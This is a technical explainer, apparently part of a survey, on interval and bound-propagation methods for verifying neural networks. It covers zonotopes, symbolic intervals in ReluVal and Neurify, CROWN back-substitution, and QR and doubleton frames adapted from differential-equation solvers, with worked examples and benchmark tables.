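For the steering angle, DeepZ's smaller error gives the tightest bounds. For y1, all three rules give a width of 4, because a flatter slope reduces the contribution of x1 by exactly as much as it increases the two errors. A flatter slope does give a tighter interval right after the ReLU, because the interval for h is [λl, u] and a smaller λ extends it less far below zero.

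### When a box is tighter

DeepZ's form for an unstable neuron always allows some negative values, even though a ReLU never outputs one. For z in [−2, 2], it gives h the interval [−1, 2], while IBP gives [0, 2], which is exact. For any single unstable neuron, the zonotope's interval is wider than the IBP interval computed from the same l and u, by a factor of up to two. The zonotope makes up for this only if later layers combine neurons so that their shared terms cancel.

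The effect is larger for several neurons together. In the example network, the true pairs (h1, h2) fill a triangle of area 2, while IBP's square has area 4 and the zonotope, an octagon, has area 7. The octagon leaves out the impossible corner (2, 2) but includes many pairs with negative coordinates. DeepZ minimizes the area for each neuron separately, and Singh and colleagues note that minimizing the volume of the whole zonotope would take too much computation.

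Suppose the next layer contains the neurons ReLU(y1) and ReLU(y1 − 3). The zonotope's interval for y1, [−1, 3], shows that ReLU(y1 − 3) is inactive, and IBP's interval, [0, 4], shows that ReLU(y1) is active. With either interval alone, the other neuron would be treated as unstable. With their intersection, [0, 3], both neurons are stable and neither needs a new symbol.

A verifier can therefore tighten its bounds by running IBP alongside the zonotope and using the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound. This is sound because the ReLU step only requires that the true z lies in [l, u]. The IBP pass takes little computation compared with the zonotope calculation.

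For sigmoid and tanh, DeepZ uses the smaller of the slopes at l and u, which keeps the output interval exactly [f(l), f(u)]. De Figueiredo and Stolfi call this kind of choice a minimum-range approximation. It has a larger error than a line through the two endpoints of the curve. For tanh on [−1, 1], DeepZ's slope is 0.42 and its error radius is 0.34. The line through the endpoints would have an error of only 0.08, but it would allow outputs of up to 0.84, while tanh stays below 0.77 on this interval.

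### Layers with many unstable neurons

Zonotopes do not stop the bounds from growing exponentially when nearly all neurons are unstable. Suppose every neuron in a layer has an interval close to [−r, r]. After the ReLU, IBP treats each neuron as varying independently with radius r/2, while DeepZ adds an independent error of radius r/4 to each neuron. In the next layer, DeepZ's errors alone produce half the radius that IBP would compute from the same intervals.

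Each such layer can therefore at most double the zonotope's improvement over IBP, which limits the improvement to a factor of 16 after four layers. With Gaussian weights of variance 2/n, the zonotope's radii still grow by a factor of at least about 0.28√n per layer, compared with 0.56√n for IBP.

The zonotope is exact if its own bounds show that every neuron is stable. For x1 in [0.5, 0.7] and x2 in [−0.1, 0.1], it gives y1 the true range [1.0, 1.4] in one pass, without a Jacobian. Large improvements over IBP are therefore most likely when the input box is small enough to leave most neurons stable.

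As with the mean-value form, shrinking the box does not reduce the relative overestimation if the box stays centred on a kink. On [−h, h]², the zonotope gives y1 the interval [−h, 3h], which is twice as wide as the true range for every h. Stolfi and de Figueiredo's result that the error shrinks quadratically requires a twice-differentiable function, and ReLU is not differentiable at 0.

### From computer graphics to DeepZ

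Comba and Stolfi developed affine arithmetic for computer graphics. In one test, a program had to find the grid cells that a curve passes through, by discarding every region where the bounds excluded zero. Interval arithmetic took 847 evaluations and kept 180 empty cells, while affine arithmetic took 451 evaluations and kept four.

Program analysts later used affine forms to bound the variables of numerical programs. They used one kind of noise symbol for uncertain inputs and another for the analysis's own approximation errors, which shows how much each contributes to a bound's width. When an analysis cannot determine which branch a program will take, it has to follow both and enclose the results in a single set, an operation called a join.

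*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) brought this approach to neural networks. It treats a network as a program and defines how each fully connected or convolutional layer changes a set of possible values. It can represent these sets as zonotopes. According to Singh and colleagues, AI2 handles the ReLU with a general-purpose join, which is slow and imprecise.

DeepZ replaced the join with the formula above, whose running time for each neuron is proportional to the number of symbols. It also added support for sigmoid and tanh activations and for residual networks (networks with skip connections). On a digit-recognition network with 610 hidden neurons, DeepZ was much faster and more precise than AI2. It matched the precision of Fast-Lin, a tool that substitutes linear bounds backwards through the network, and was up to 2.5 times as fast.

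DeepZ also accounts for rounding errors, which take more care here than in interval arithmetic. Rounding an interval's endpoints outwards only widens it. Changing a shared symbol's coefficient in either direction changes the relation between two quantities and can exclude their true values. Comba and Stolfi add a bound on all the rounding errors to the coefficient of the new symbol, while DeepZ stores every coefficient as a narrow interval. (Krukowski and colleagues describe their 2024 method as the first to give guaranteed bounds despite rounding, but DeepZ had done this six years earlier.)

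### Cost in time and memory

A zonotope starts with one noise symbol per uncertain input and gains one for every unstable neuron. Since each neuron in the current layer may need a coefficient for every symbol introduced so far, memory and time grow with depth.

*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) gives the running time for L steps on a vector of p values as proportional to Lp² for boxes and L²p³ for zonotopes. If all neurons are unstable, there are about kp symbols at step k, so multiplying their coefficients by a p × p weight matrix takes about kp³ multiplications. The total over L steps is roughly L²p³/2.

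For a network with 100 inputs and five layers of width 100, zonotope propagation takes 15 million multiplications, compared with 100,000 for IBP. At the last layer, it stores up to 50,000 coefficients, while IBP stores 200 numbers.

Stable neurons add no symbols, so the cost depends on the network and on the size of the input box. Singh and colleagues verified a convolutional digit network with 34,688 hidden neurons, which they had trained for provable robustness. For each of 100 test images, DeepZ tried to prove that no perturbation up to a given size could change the label:

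| Perturbation size | Proved robust (%) | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 79 | 7 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 17 |

The time more than triples because larger perturbations make more neurons unstable. A similar network with 88,500 hidden neurons took 133 seconds per image at the smallest of these perturbations, also with 97 per cent proved robust. Both networks were trained in a way that favours tight bounds, so the percentages do not apply to ordinary networks.

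One way to limit the computation is order reduction, which replaces the zonotope with a slightly larger one that has fewer symbols. Müller and colleagues build it into their CH-zonotope, whose representation stays the same size from step to step.

### Precision compared with IBP

Krukowski and colleagues compared affine arithmetic with IBP on image classifiers, using inputs near the boundary between two classes. They measured the widest interval among the output probabilities and compared it with the range they found by random sampling.

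On networks with ordinary training, IBP's intervals reached width 1 even for moderate perturbations, so they allowed any probability from 0 to 1. Affine arithmetic still gave informative intervals for large perturbations. On medium and large convolutional networks for handwritten digits, its intervals were close to the sampled range, and therefore at least as close to the true range.

Affine arithmetic has less of an advantage over IBP for networks trained with IBP, and on a small digit dataset the advantage shrank further as the perturbation size in training increased. For these networks, IBP may be precise enough and takes much less computation. Affine arithmetic is most useful for networks already trained without regard to interval bounds, because it tightens the bounds without changing the weights.

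## Symbolic intervals and linear bounds

A zonotope gains a noise symbol for every unstable ReLU, so it takes more memory and time in deeper networks. Linear bounds avoid this growth by enclosing each neuron between two linear functions of the network's inputs. Contributions from the same input along different paths can still cancel, but the bounds lose precision at unstable ReLUs. The loss depends on which lines replace the ReLU and on when the program converts the functions to numeric bounds.

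### Symbolic intervals in ReluVal

ReluVal, the verifier by Wang and colleagues, stores a lower and an upper linear function of the inputs for every neuron. It computes them layer by layer:

1. In the first layer, both functions equal the neuron's weighted sum.
2. In later affine layers, a neuron's upper function combines positive weights with the upper functions of the previous layer and negative weights with the lower functions. Its lower function does the reverse. The program adds up the coefficients of each input, so opposite contributions cancel.
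3. At a ReLU, the program computes the minimum of the lower function and the maximum of the upper function over the input box. If the minimum is at least zero, it keeps both functions. If the maximum is at most zero, it sets both to zero.
4. Otherwise the neuron is unstable. The program sets the lower function to zero. If the upper function can be negative, it replaces that function with its maximum, a constant.

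In an example from Wang and colleagues, x lies in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5]. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(2x + 3y), another computes ReLU(x + y), and the network outputs the first minus the second. IBP gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22]. Both weighted sums are positive for all these inputs, so ReluVal keeps their formulas and subtracts them to get x + 2y, whose range [6, 16] is exact.

The fourth step discards how an unstable neuron depends on the inputs. In the example network, both hidden neurons are unstable, so ReluVal replaces each with [0, 2]. It then gives y1 the interval [0, 4] and y2 the interval [−2, 2], as IBP does. Symbolic intervals improve on IBP only where enough neurons are stable.

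The same happens in the steering network, which computes ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x − y) on the same input box. The second neuron is unstable, so its upper function becomes the constant 5, and the output interval is IBP's [6, 27]. In an earlier draft, Wang and colleagues obtained the correct lower limit of 8 by keeping x − y as the upper function. That step, which the rule in the published version avoids, is unsound because x − y is less than ReLU(x − y) wherever x − y is negative. Applied to z − ReLU(z), it would give a lower limit of 0, but the value at z = −1 is −1.

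### Splitting and monotonicity

When the bounds are too loose to prove a property, ReluVal halves the range of the input with the largest product of interval width and derivative bound. In the example network, this rule first picks x1, which is the wrong input for tightening y1.

Derivative bounds have a second use that works better here. If an output never decreases as an input increases, its maximum occurs at that input's upper limit and its minimum at the lower limit. The derivative of y1 with respect to x1 lies in [0, 2], so the program can bound y1 by testing x1 = 1 and x1 = −1 alone. At x1 = 1, the weighted sums are 1 + x2 and 1 − x2. Neither is ever negative, so the symbolic interval for y1 is exactly 2. At x1 = −1 both neurons are inactive and y1 is 0. Together these give the true range, [0, 2]. (ReluVal's published rule asks for a derivative that is strictly positive or negative,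 but one that never changes sign is enough.)

### ReluVal on the ACAS Xu networks

Wang and colleagues tested ReluVal on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds, and the five outputs are scores for the possible manoeuvres. They checked ten properties from the paper on Reluplex, an earlier verifier built around a constraint solver, and five new ones. These are some of the results:

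| Property | Networks | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | over 443,560 | 14,603 |
| Distant, slow intruder: the "clear of conflict" score is never the highest | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 |
| Intruder ahead and approaching: the "clear of conflict" score is never the lowest | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 |
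| Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly: the "clear of conflict" score is never the lowest | 42 | 13,920 | 442 |
| Intruder far away: the network advises "clear of conflict" | 1 | 220,331 | 47 |

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, but the speed-up ranged from almost none to more than 24,000 times. ReluVal's total time over all fifteen properties was at most about one eighth of Reluplex's. The exact ratio is unknown because Reluplex ran out of time on some properties. Part of the speed-up probably comes from parallel processing, because ReluVal can check its sub-boxes independently on a 16-core server.

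Compared with splitting with plain IBP, symbolic intervals cut the average number of successive splits by 49 per cent and the running time by 99.99 per cent. The running time falls much more because each further level of splitting can double the number of boxes.

ReluVal also found a violation in each of 40 cases where one existed, while a gradient-based attack found 24 with 50 starting points and 6 with 10. Some violations that Reluplex had reported turned out to be rounding errors, which ReluVal avoids by rounding its bounds outwards.

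These results depend on having only five inputs. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 images robust when each pixel could change by up to 1 unit and 721 when it could change by up to 2. At 5 units it proved almost none, and more attempts timed out as the allowed change grew.

### Sloped bounds in Neurify

ReluVal's successor, Neurify, keeps part of the formula at an unstable neuron. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines. For a weighted sum z in [l, u], with l < 0 < u, they are

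u/(u − l)·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l)·(z − l)

These are the edges of the parallelogram that DeepZ uses. The upper line is at most −ul/(u − l) above the true value, while ReluVal's constant can be too high by u. For z in [−2, 2], the largest error is 1 with the line and 2 with the constant.

When a neuron's lower and upper functions differ, Neurify computes a separate range for each function and uses that range to choose the function's line. This is sound because ReLU never decreases, so applying it to a lower bound on z gives a lower bound on ReLU(z).

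In the example network, each h lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives x1 ≤ y1 ≤ x1 + 2, so y1 lies in [−1, 3]. For the steering angle, Neurify computes [7.67, 26.17]. Both results match DeepZ's, but Neurify stores only two functions per neuron, regardless of how many unstable neurons came before it.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) notes that Neurify's interval does not always lie inside ReluVal's. In this example, Neurify's interval for y1 includes negative values and ReluVal's does not. On average, though, Neurify's sloped lines removed 59.64 per cent more of the overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals.

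### Back-substitution

Neurify computes its functions from the inputs forwards, so it has to fix a neuron's lower and upper functions before it knows how later layers will combine them. Back-substitution starts from the output instead. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, present it as a method called CROWN. To find an upper bound on an output, the program takes these steps:

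1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values h.
2. Replace each h that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each h that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
3. Each line is a linear function of a weighted sum z. Write z in terms of the previous layer's values and add up the coefficients.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, using the signs of the new coefficients, until only the inputs remain.
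5. Compute the maximum of the resulting function over the input box.

For a lower bound, the program swaps the lines in the second step and computes a minimum at the end. The interval rule for one affine layer gives this minimum exactly, as it does the maximum for an upper bound. The program converts the output expression to an interval only once, at the inputs, so IBP's repeated boxing never widens it directly.

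In the example network, both weighted sums lie in [−2, 2]. The upper line is z/2 + 1, as in Neurify, and zero is a valid lower line. For y1 = h1 + h2, both coefficients are positive, so the upper bound is

y1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

and the lower bound is 0. For y2 = h1 − h2, the coefficient of h2 is negative, so the upper bound uses the upper line for h1 and zero for h2. It is (x1 + x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The lower bound is −2 in the same way. Back-substitution therefore gives [0, 3] for y1 and [−2, 2] for y2.

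This is enough to prove that a later neuron computing ReLU(y1 − 3) is inactive, which IBP cannot do.

When more layers follow, the order of the calculation affects the bounds. Suppose the next layer computes y1 − y2, which equals 2·h2 and has the true range [0, 4]. A forward pass with the same lines has already replaced h1 by its upper line in the upper function of y1 and by zero in the lower function of y2. As a result, h1 no longer cancels in the subtraction, and the computed interval is [−2, 5]. Back-substitution first adds the coefficients of h1, which are 1 and −1, so h1 cancels before a line replaces it, and the result is [0, 4]. Merging the two affine layers would also work here, but back-substitution can continue through ReLUs.

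### The choice of lines

The best upper line for an unstable ReLU connects (l, 0) and (u, u). Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz, 2022) describes the rule for choosing the lower line in CROWN and in DeepPoly, another verifier based on back-substitution. The rule uses z if u ≥ |l| and zero otherwise, which minimizes the area between the upper and lower lines.

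For the interval [−1, 5], the line z leaves an area of 3, while zero leaves 15. For [−2, 2] the areas are equal, so area does not decide which line is better. The two choices nevertheless give very different bounds:

| Method | y1 | y2 | Steering angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | [0, 4] | [−2, 2] | [6, 27] |
| Neurify | [−1, 3] | [−2, 2] | [7.67, 26.17] |
| Back-substitution, lower line 0 | [0, 3] | [−2, 2] | [7.67, 27] |
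| Back-substitution, lower line z | [−2, 3] | [−3, 3] | [7.67, 26] |
| True range | [0, 2] | [−2, 2] | [8, 26] |

On a tie, the rule, as Kern and colleagues print it, selects z, which is the worse choice for the example network. The rule also selects z for the steering network, but there it gives the exact upper limit, 26. Both choices are sound, so a program can compute both bounds and intersect them.

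The switch between lines can make bounds looser on a smaller box. If x2 lies in [−1, 1] and x1 in [−1, 0.99], both weighted sums lie in [−2, 1.99], so the rule takes zero and the lower limit of y1 is 0. Narrowing the range of x1 to [−0.98, 0.99] puts the sums in [−1.98, 1.99], so the rule takes z and the lower limit drops to −1.96. Kern and colleagues prevent this during splitting by keeping the larger box's bounds wherever they are tighter, for hidden neurons as well as outputs.

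CROWN differs from Fast-Lin, which requires parallel lines, mainly in allowing the lower and upper lines to have different slopes. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN could certify perturbations up to 26 per cent larger. CROWN also covers sigmoid and tanh. For positive z these curves bend downwards, so a tangent lies above the curve and a line through the curve's endpoints lies below it. For negative z their positions are reversed. If the interval contains zero, the upper line usually starts at the curve's left endpoint and touches the curve again on the positive side.

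### What separate relaxations miss

Back-substitution still overestimates the maximum of y1 by 1 because it bounds each ReLU separately. At the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both weighted sums are 1, so each h is 1 and their sum is 2. The lines allow each h to be as large as 1.5 at this input, which gives a sum of 3.

Better lines cannot remove this error, because the values h1 = h2 = 1.5 satisfy every linear constraint that holds for each ReLU separately on [−2, 2]. Even a linear program with all of these constraints would therefore return 3. Getting below 3 requires either constraints that link the two neurons, such as those Khalife and colleagues use, or splitting the problem into cases.

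Neurify splits an unstable neuron with a large influence on the output into two cases, z > 0 and z ≤ 0, and gives both to a linear solver. If neither case allows a violation, the property holds. If the solver finds a possible violation, Neurify checks it by running the real network on that input, and splits another neuron if the violation was false.

In the example network, splitting only the first neuron leaves the limit at 3, because when that neuron is active, the input (1, 1) gives h1 = 2 and the upper line still allows h2 = 1. Splitting both neurons produces the same four triangles as the hyperplane cuts and lowers the limit to 2. Wang, Pei and colleagues report that Neurify was on average 20 times as fast as ReluVal and could handle networks ten times as large as earlier verifiers.

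### Intervals for the hidden neurons

The lines depend on l and u, so a program needs an interval for every hidden neuron before it can substitute. If these intervals come from IBP, their excess width makes the lines looser than necessary. For the earlier neuron ReLU(y1 − 3), IBP's interval [−3, 1] gives the upper line y1/4, and back-substitution then bounds the output by 3/4. If the program instead bounds y1 − 3 by back-substitution, the resulting interval shows that the neuron is inactive, so its output is 0.

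The better intervals require a separate back-substitution for every hidden layer, and each goes through all the layers before it. Kern and colleagues note that the number of passes therefore grows quadratically with the number of layers. For a network with 100 inputs and five layers of width 100, the approximate numbers of multiplications are:

| Calculation | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| IBP for all layers | 100,000 |
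| IBP, then back-substitution for one output | 180,000 |
| Forward pass with two linear functions per neuron | 8 million |
| Zonotope with all neurons unstable | 15 million |
| Back-substitution for every neuron | 20 million |

Back-substitution for one output takes little computation because it multiplies a single row of coefficients by each weight matrix, but bounding a whole layer requires a row for every neuron. A program can save much of this work by running IBP first and applying back-substitution only to the neurons that IBP leaves unstable, since a stable neuron needs no relaxation. The full calculation is still practical for fairly large networks. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN takes about a minute on one processor core to certify a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

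Some recent methods still use IBP's intervals. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) searches for the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs in networks with polynomial activation functions. It takes the intervals for hidden neurons from IBP, substitutes linear bounds back to the inputs, and then splits the inputs or hidden neurons that contribute most to the remaining gap.

### Fresh variables

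A forward pass can treat selected neurons as additional inputs to recover some of the cancellation it normally misses. The program stores each selected neuron's lower and upper functions and passes a new symbol, called a fresh variable, to the next layer. It replaces the symbol with one of the stored functions only when it needs a bound.

With zero as the lower line and h1 as a fresh variable, y1 in the example network lies between h1 and h1 + z2/2 + 1, and y2 lies between h1 − z2/2 − 1 and h1. Subtracting these bounds to get y1 − y2 cancels h1 and leaves an interval from 0 to z2 + 2, which gives the exact range [0, 4]. Making h2 the fresh variable instead leaves the bounds at [−2, 5], because the loss of precision comes from h1.

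More fresh variables can also make the bounds worse. A fresh variable hides the earlier symbols in a neuron's formula, so those symbols can no longer cancel against the same symbols elsewhere. If every unstable neuron in a layer gets a fresh variable, the next layer may contain no reference to the original inputs. On an ACAS Xu network, Kern and colleagues assigned fresh variables to the earliest unstable neurons, as the earlier tool NeuroDiff does. As they added variables, the upper bound first improved and then became much looser.

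The verifier DPNeurifyFV limits the number of fresh variables in each layer to a fixed fraction of the neurons that are active or unstable. It chooses each layer's unstable neurons with the widest intervals, because using both bounds of such a neuron at once loosens the bounds most. It adds no fresh variables in the last hidden layer, because they could not cancel before the output. The verifier combines these variables with Neurify's separate ranges, the adaptive lower line and input splitting.

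Kern and colleagues tested it on four ACAS Xu properties for each of the 45 networks, which makes 180 tasks. They ran each tool on a single thread for up to 60 seconds per task, and allowed DPNeurifyFV 20 fresh variables in total and at most half of the eligible neurons in a layer. The times below cover only the tasks that each tool solved:

| Verifier | Tasks solved | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
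| nnenum | 175 | 1,048 |
| ZoPE (zonotopes with input splitting) | 176 | 206 |
| DPNeurifyFV without fresh variables | 169 | 1,391 |
| DPNeurifyFV with NeuroDiff's selection rule | 178 | 76 |
| DPNeurifyFV | 178 | 53 |

When Kern and colleagues removed features in turn, fresh variables made the largest difference. Their selection rule had a smaller effect, reducing the time by about 30 per cent compared with NeuroDiff's rule. The method relies on splitting inputs, so these results do not carry over to image classifiers with hundreds of inputs.

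The comparison with nnenum is also dated. That tool scored highest on ACAS Xu in the 2021 round of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between neural network verifiers. The competition has since held more rounds. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the sixth, and *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced a seventh for July 2026. DPNeurifyFV's lead over nnenum in 2022 therefore doesn't show how it would rank against current verifiers.

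## Carrying a coordinate frame from step to step

A box fits a rotated set loosely because its sides must stay parallel to the coordinate axes. Solvers for differential equations avoid this restriction by using a box with tilted axes and choosing new axes at every step. Unlike a zonotope, a tilted box takes a fixed amount of memory, but it is hard to choose axes that stay useful over many steps.

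### Why smaller steps do not help

For Moore's oscillator, y1′ = y2 and y2′ = −y1, re-boxing widens the set by a factor per turn that approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps shrink. Kahan (1968), in *A More Complete Interval Arithmetic*, finds the same exponential growth in continuous time. The upper limit of y1 must rise at the rate of the largest y2 in the box, and the lower limit can rise only at the rate of the smallest. The width of y1 therefore grows at a rate equal to the width of y2, and vice versa. If the two widths start equal, both grow like e^t, which gives a factor of e^(2π) over one turn, when t = 2π.

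Larger steps would wrap less often, but a solver approximates the solution within each step, and a longer step makes that approximation worse.

For a linear step x → Mx, each re-boxing multiplies the radii by |M|. In the long run, the radii grow by a factor of ρ(|M|) per step, while the true set grows by ρ(M), where the spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues. For a rotation through an angle α of up to 90 degrees, ρ(M) is 1, and Neumaier gives ρ(|M|) as cos α + sin α. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) points out that the iteration x → Mx + b converges if ρ(M) is below 1, but that its interval version may diverge if ρ(|M|) is above 1. For example, a 45-degree rotation that also shrinks the set by a tenth has a ρ(M) of 0.9 and a ρ(|M|) of about 1.27.

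### Carrying a parallelepiped

Moore's remedy, published in 1965, was to let the coordinates move with the solution. The program stores a centre c, a square matrix A and a vector of radii r. Together they describe the set of all points c + As, where each coordinate sᵢ lies between −rᵢ and rᵢ. This set is a parallelogram in the plane and a parallelepiped in higher dimensions. The columns of A, called the frame, give the directions of its edges.

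Suppose that a step maps x to Mx plus an error of at most eᵢ in coordinate i. A point c + As moves to Mc + MAs plus the error. To describe the result in a new frame A′, the program multiplies the deviation from the centre by the inverse of A′, which gives the new radii

r′ = |A′⁻¹MA| r + |A′⁻¹| e

The method has to multiply the three matrices before taking absolute values. Otherwise it loses the cancellation between them, as IBP does with two unmerged affine layers.

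Ordinary re-boxing uses the coordinate axes at every step, so A and A′ are both the identity matrix and the formula becomes r′ = |M|r + e. The parallelepiped method uses A′ = MA, so A′⁻¹MA is the identity and r′ = r + |A′⁻¹|e. This method maps the set exactly and boxes only the new error. For the oscillator, A is always a rotation, so each step adds at most √2 times the largest error to r.

Alefeld and Mayer add that the method avoids large overestimation only if A is not ill-conditioned, which in practice means that its columns must not become nearly parallel. Kahan judged in 1968 that the bounds from Moore's moving coordinates grew more slowly than those of the first method, "but still exponentially too fast".

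### How the frame collapses

Neumaier gives a matrix that shows the problem clearly. It advances a system near an unstable equilibrium by one step:

M has the rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7)

M doubles deviations along the direction (1.9, 2.1), halves them along (2, 3), and preserves area. If the parallelepiped method starts from the coordinate axes, its frame after ten steps is A = M¹⁰. The columns of A are about 5,800 and 3,900 long. Repeated doubling has turned both towards (1.9, 2.1), so the angle between them is only about one 22-millionth of a radian.

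In this frame, a small error across the common direction of the columns has coordinates thousands of times its size, because long steps along one column must nearly cancel long steps along the other. The program stores only the size of each coordinate, so it loses this cancellation. Converting the set back to ordinary coordinates then magnifies the error a second time.

### Re-boxing in an orthogonal frame

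Rudolf Lohner's solver AWA avoids nearly parallel columns by using only perpendicular axes. It factors MA into a product QR, where Q is orthogonal (its columns are perpendicular and have length 1) and R has only zeros below its diagonal. Q becomes the new frame, and the radii become

r′ = |R| r + |Qᵀ| e

The inverse of an orthogonal matrix Q is its transpose Qᵀ, whose entries never exceed 1 in magnitude, so converting an error into the new frame cannot magnify it much. The drawback is that the program must enclose the whole set in a new box at every step. The first axis of the new box runs along the first edge of the parallelepiped, so the box still turns with the set.

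Neumaier's matrix allows a direct comparison. Suppose that the computation starts from a single known point and that each of ten steps adds an error of up to ε to each coordinate:

| Method | New frame A′ | Radius of the first coordinate after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Re-boxing | coordinate axes | 1,111,111,111 ε |
| Parallelepiped | MA | 85,000,000 ε |
| QR | Q | 7,620 ε |
| True range | | 6,470 ε |

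Re-boxing multiplies the radius by about ρ(|M|) = 10 per step. The parallelepiped method multiplies it by about 4, because converting errors into the frame contributes a factor of 2 and converting them back contributes another. The QR method settles to the true factor of 2, and its final radius is only 18 per cent too large. Its frame soon stops turning, and R then has 2 and 1/2 on its diagonal. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, so taking the absolute values of R's entries leaves the growth rate unchanged.

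The order of the columns matters because only the first is guaranteed to lie along an axis. For example, a parallelogram that extends from its centre by ±(10, 0) along one edge direction and ±(1, 1) along the other has an area of 40. The smallest enclosing box has an area of 44 if it is aligned with the long edge, but 240 if it is aligned with the short edge. Implementations therefore sort the columns by length times radius before the factorization, so that the longest edge comes first.

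Lohner ran AWA on two test problems for Neumaier. The first was a stable linear system in which deviations shrink quickly in one direction and not at all in another, so a parallelepiped would collapse. AWA's bounds reached a width of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and stayed there up to time 1,000. The second was a nonlinear system whose orbits pass through an unstable region twice per period. The bounds stayed accurate to within 0.01 for about 20 periods from one starting point, but for only about one period from a point closer to the unstable equilibrium. Soon afterwards they were too wide to use.

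Berz and Makino developed blunting, another way to choose the parallelepiped's matrix, and Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher analyse it. Kahan preferred ellipsoids, which linear maps turn into other ellipsoids. He claimed that his bounds did not grow exponentially too fast if the uncertainties were small enough for linearized equations to describe them.

### Separating the input set from the errors

The QR method re-boxes the starting set together with the errors, although a linear step could carry the starting set exactly. A doubleton keeps the two apart. It consists of all points

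c + Cs + Qq

where s ranges over the original box of starting values and q over a box of accumulated errors. At a linear step, C becomes MC and the box for s stays the same. The columns of C may become nearly parallel without doing any harm, because the program never inverts C. It inverts only the error frame Q, which it can keep orthogonal.

Re-boxing now widens only the errors, so the loss is small when they are small compared with the starting set, as in an accurate solver. The doubleton also records how the final state depends on the starting point. Neumaier notes that AWA keeps this dependence throughout an integration, which lets it verify solutions to problems with conditions at both ends of a time interval.

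A doubleton is a zonotope with two groups of noise symbols. The first group has one permanent symbol for each input, and the second has a fixed number of symbols that together cover all the errors.

### From time steps to layers

Krukowski and colleagues adapted doubletons to neural networks. An affine layer with weights W replaces c by Wc + b, C by WC and Q by WQ. This is exact and requires no inverse. At a nonlinear layer, the program approximates the function by a linear map L and bounds the remaining error. For a ReLU layer, L is a diagonal matrix of slopes, one per neuron, and each unstable neuron has an error radius μ, as in affine arithmetic. The input part becomes LC. The program then combines the old and new errors in a new frame Q′, which gives the error radii

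q′ = |Q′⁻¹LQ| q + |Q′⁻¹| μ

where q now stands for the old radii. Krukowski and colleagues describe three strategies for choosing Q′:

1. Use LQ itself, as in the parallelepiped method. This requires LQ to be square and invertible.
2. Use the orthogonal factor from a QR factorization of LQ.
3. Sort the columns of LQ by the widths of the error intervals, then factor.

They also suggest starting with the first strategy and switching to the third when LQ is singular or nearly so. In a ReLU network, the switch will usually happen at once, because even one inactive neuron makes LQ singular: its slope of 0 puts a row of zeros into the matrix.

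Neural networks mostly lack the conditions that make frames so effective for differential equations. Over a short time step, the solution map of a differential equation is close to the identity, so the frame turns only slightly and the new error is tiny. A network layer, however, can mix all its inputs, and a ReLU with the input interval [−r, r] adds an error of r/4. A solver can also shorten a step whose error is too large, but a network layer can't be divided into smaller steps in the same way. Splitting the input box helps, but less than it would for a smooth function, because the ReLU has a kink.

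The state of a differential equation also has a fixed dimension, while layers differ in width. After a layer with more outputs than inputs, the error columns no longer span the whole space, and the QR factorization supplies the missing directions. After a layer with fewer outputs, there are more columns than the new frame can hold. In that case, Krukowski and colleagues build the frame from the leading square block of the matrix, and the program has to enclose the remaining columns in a box aligned with that frame.

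### Frames in the example network

The example network gives y1 and y2 the same intervals with doubletons as with affine arithmetic, [−1, 3] and [−2, 2]. At the first ReLU layer there are no earlier errors to combine, so nothing is lost. Suppose now that the network applies a ReLU to y1 and to y2 and that a further layer computes the sum and the difference of the two results. At the second ReLU layer, the two old error symbols meet two new ones, and a doubleton has to enclose all four in a frame with two columns. The table shows the part of each value's radius that comes from errors:

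| Error frame | The two ReLU outputs | Their sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| All four symbols (affine arithmetic) | 1.125 and 1 | 1.625 and 1.625 |
| Coordinate axes | 1.125 and 1 | 2.125 and 2.125 |
| Parallelepiped, LQ | 1.875 and 1.25 | 1.875 and 1.875 |
| Orthogonal, from QR | 1.59 and 1.54 | 1.97 and 1.78 |

The coordinate axes give the tightest bounds directly after the ReLU but the loosest bounds one layer later. The tilted frames are looser at first but tighter a layer later, because they keep part of the relation between the two errors, and the next layer's bounds depend on that relation. A program can get tight bounds at both points by computing the neurons' intervals before it re-boxes the errors.

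No two-column frame matches affine arithmetic here. The new errors are as large as the old ones, so re-boxing them loosens the bounds considerably. In a differential equation solver, the corresponding loss would affect only a thin margin around the set.

### Tests on image classifiers

Krukowski and colleagues compared doubletons, affine arithmetic and IBP on four image datasets. Three contain digits: MNIST, SVHN (in colour) and Digits, a small set of 8 × 8 images. The fourth is CIFAR-10. They used a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons for Digits, and convolutional networks in up to three sizes for the others. They trained each kind of network both with and without IBP.

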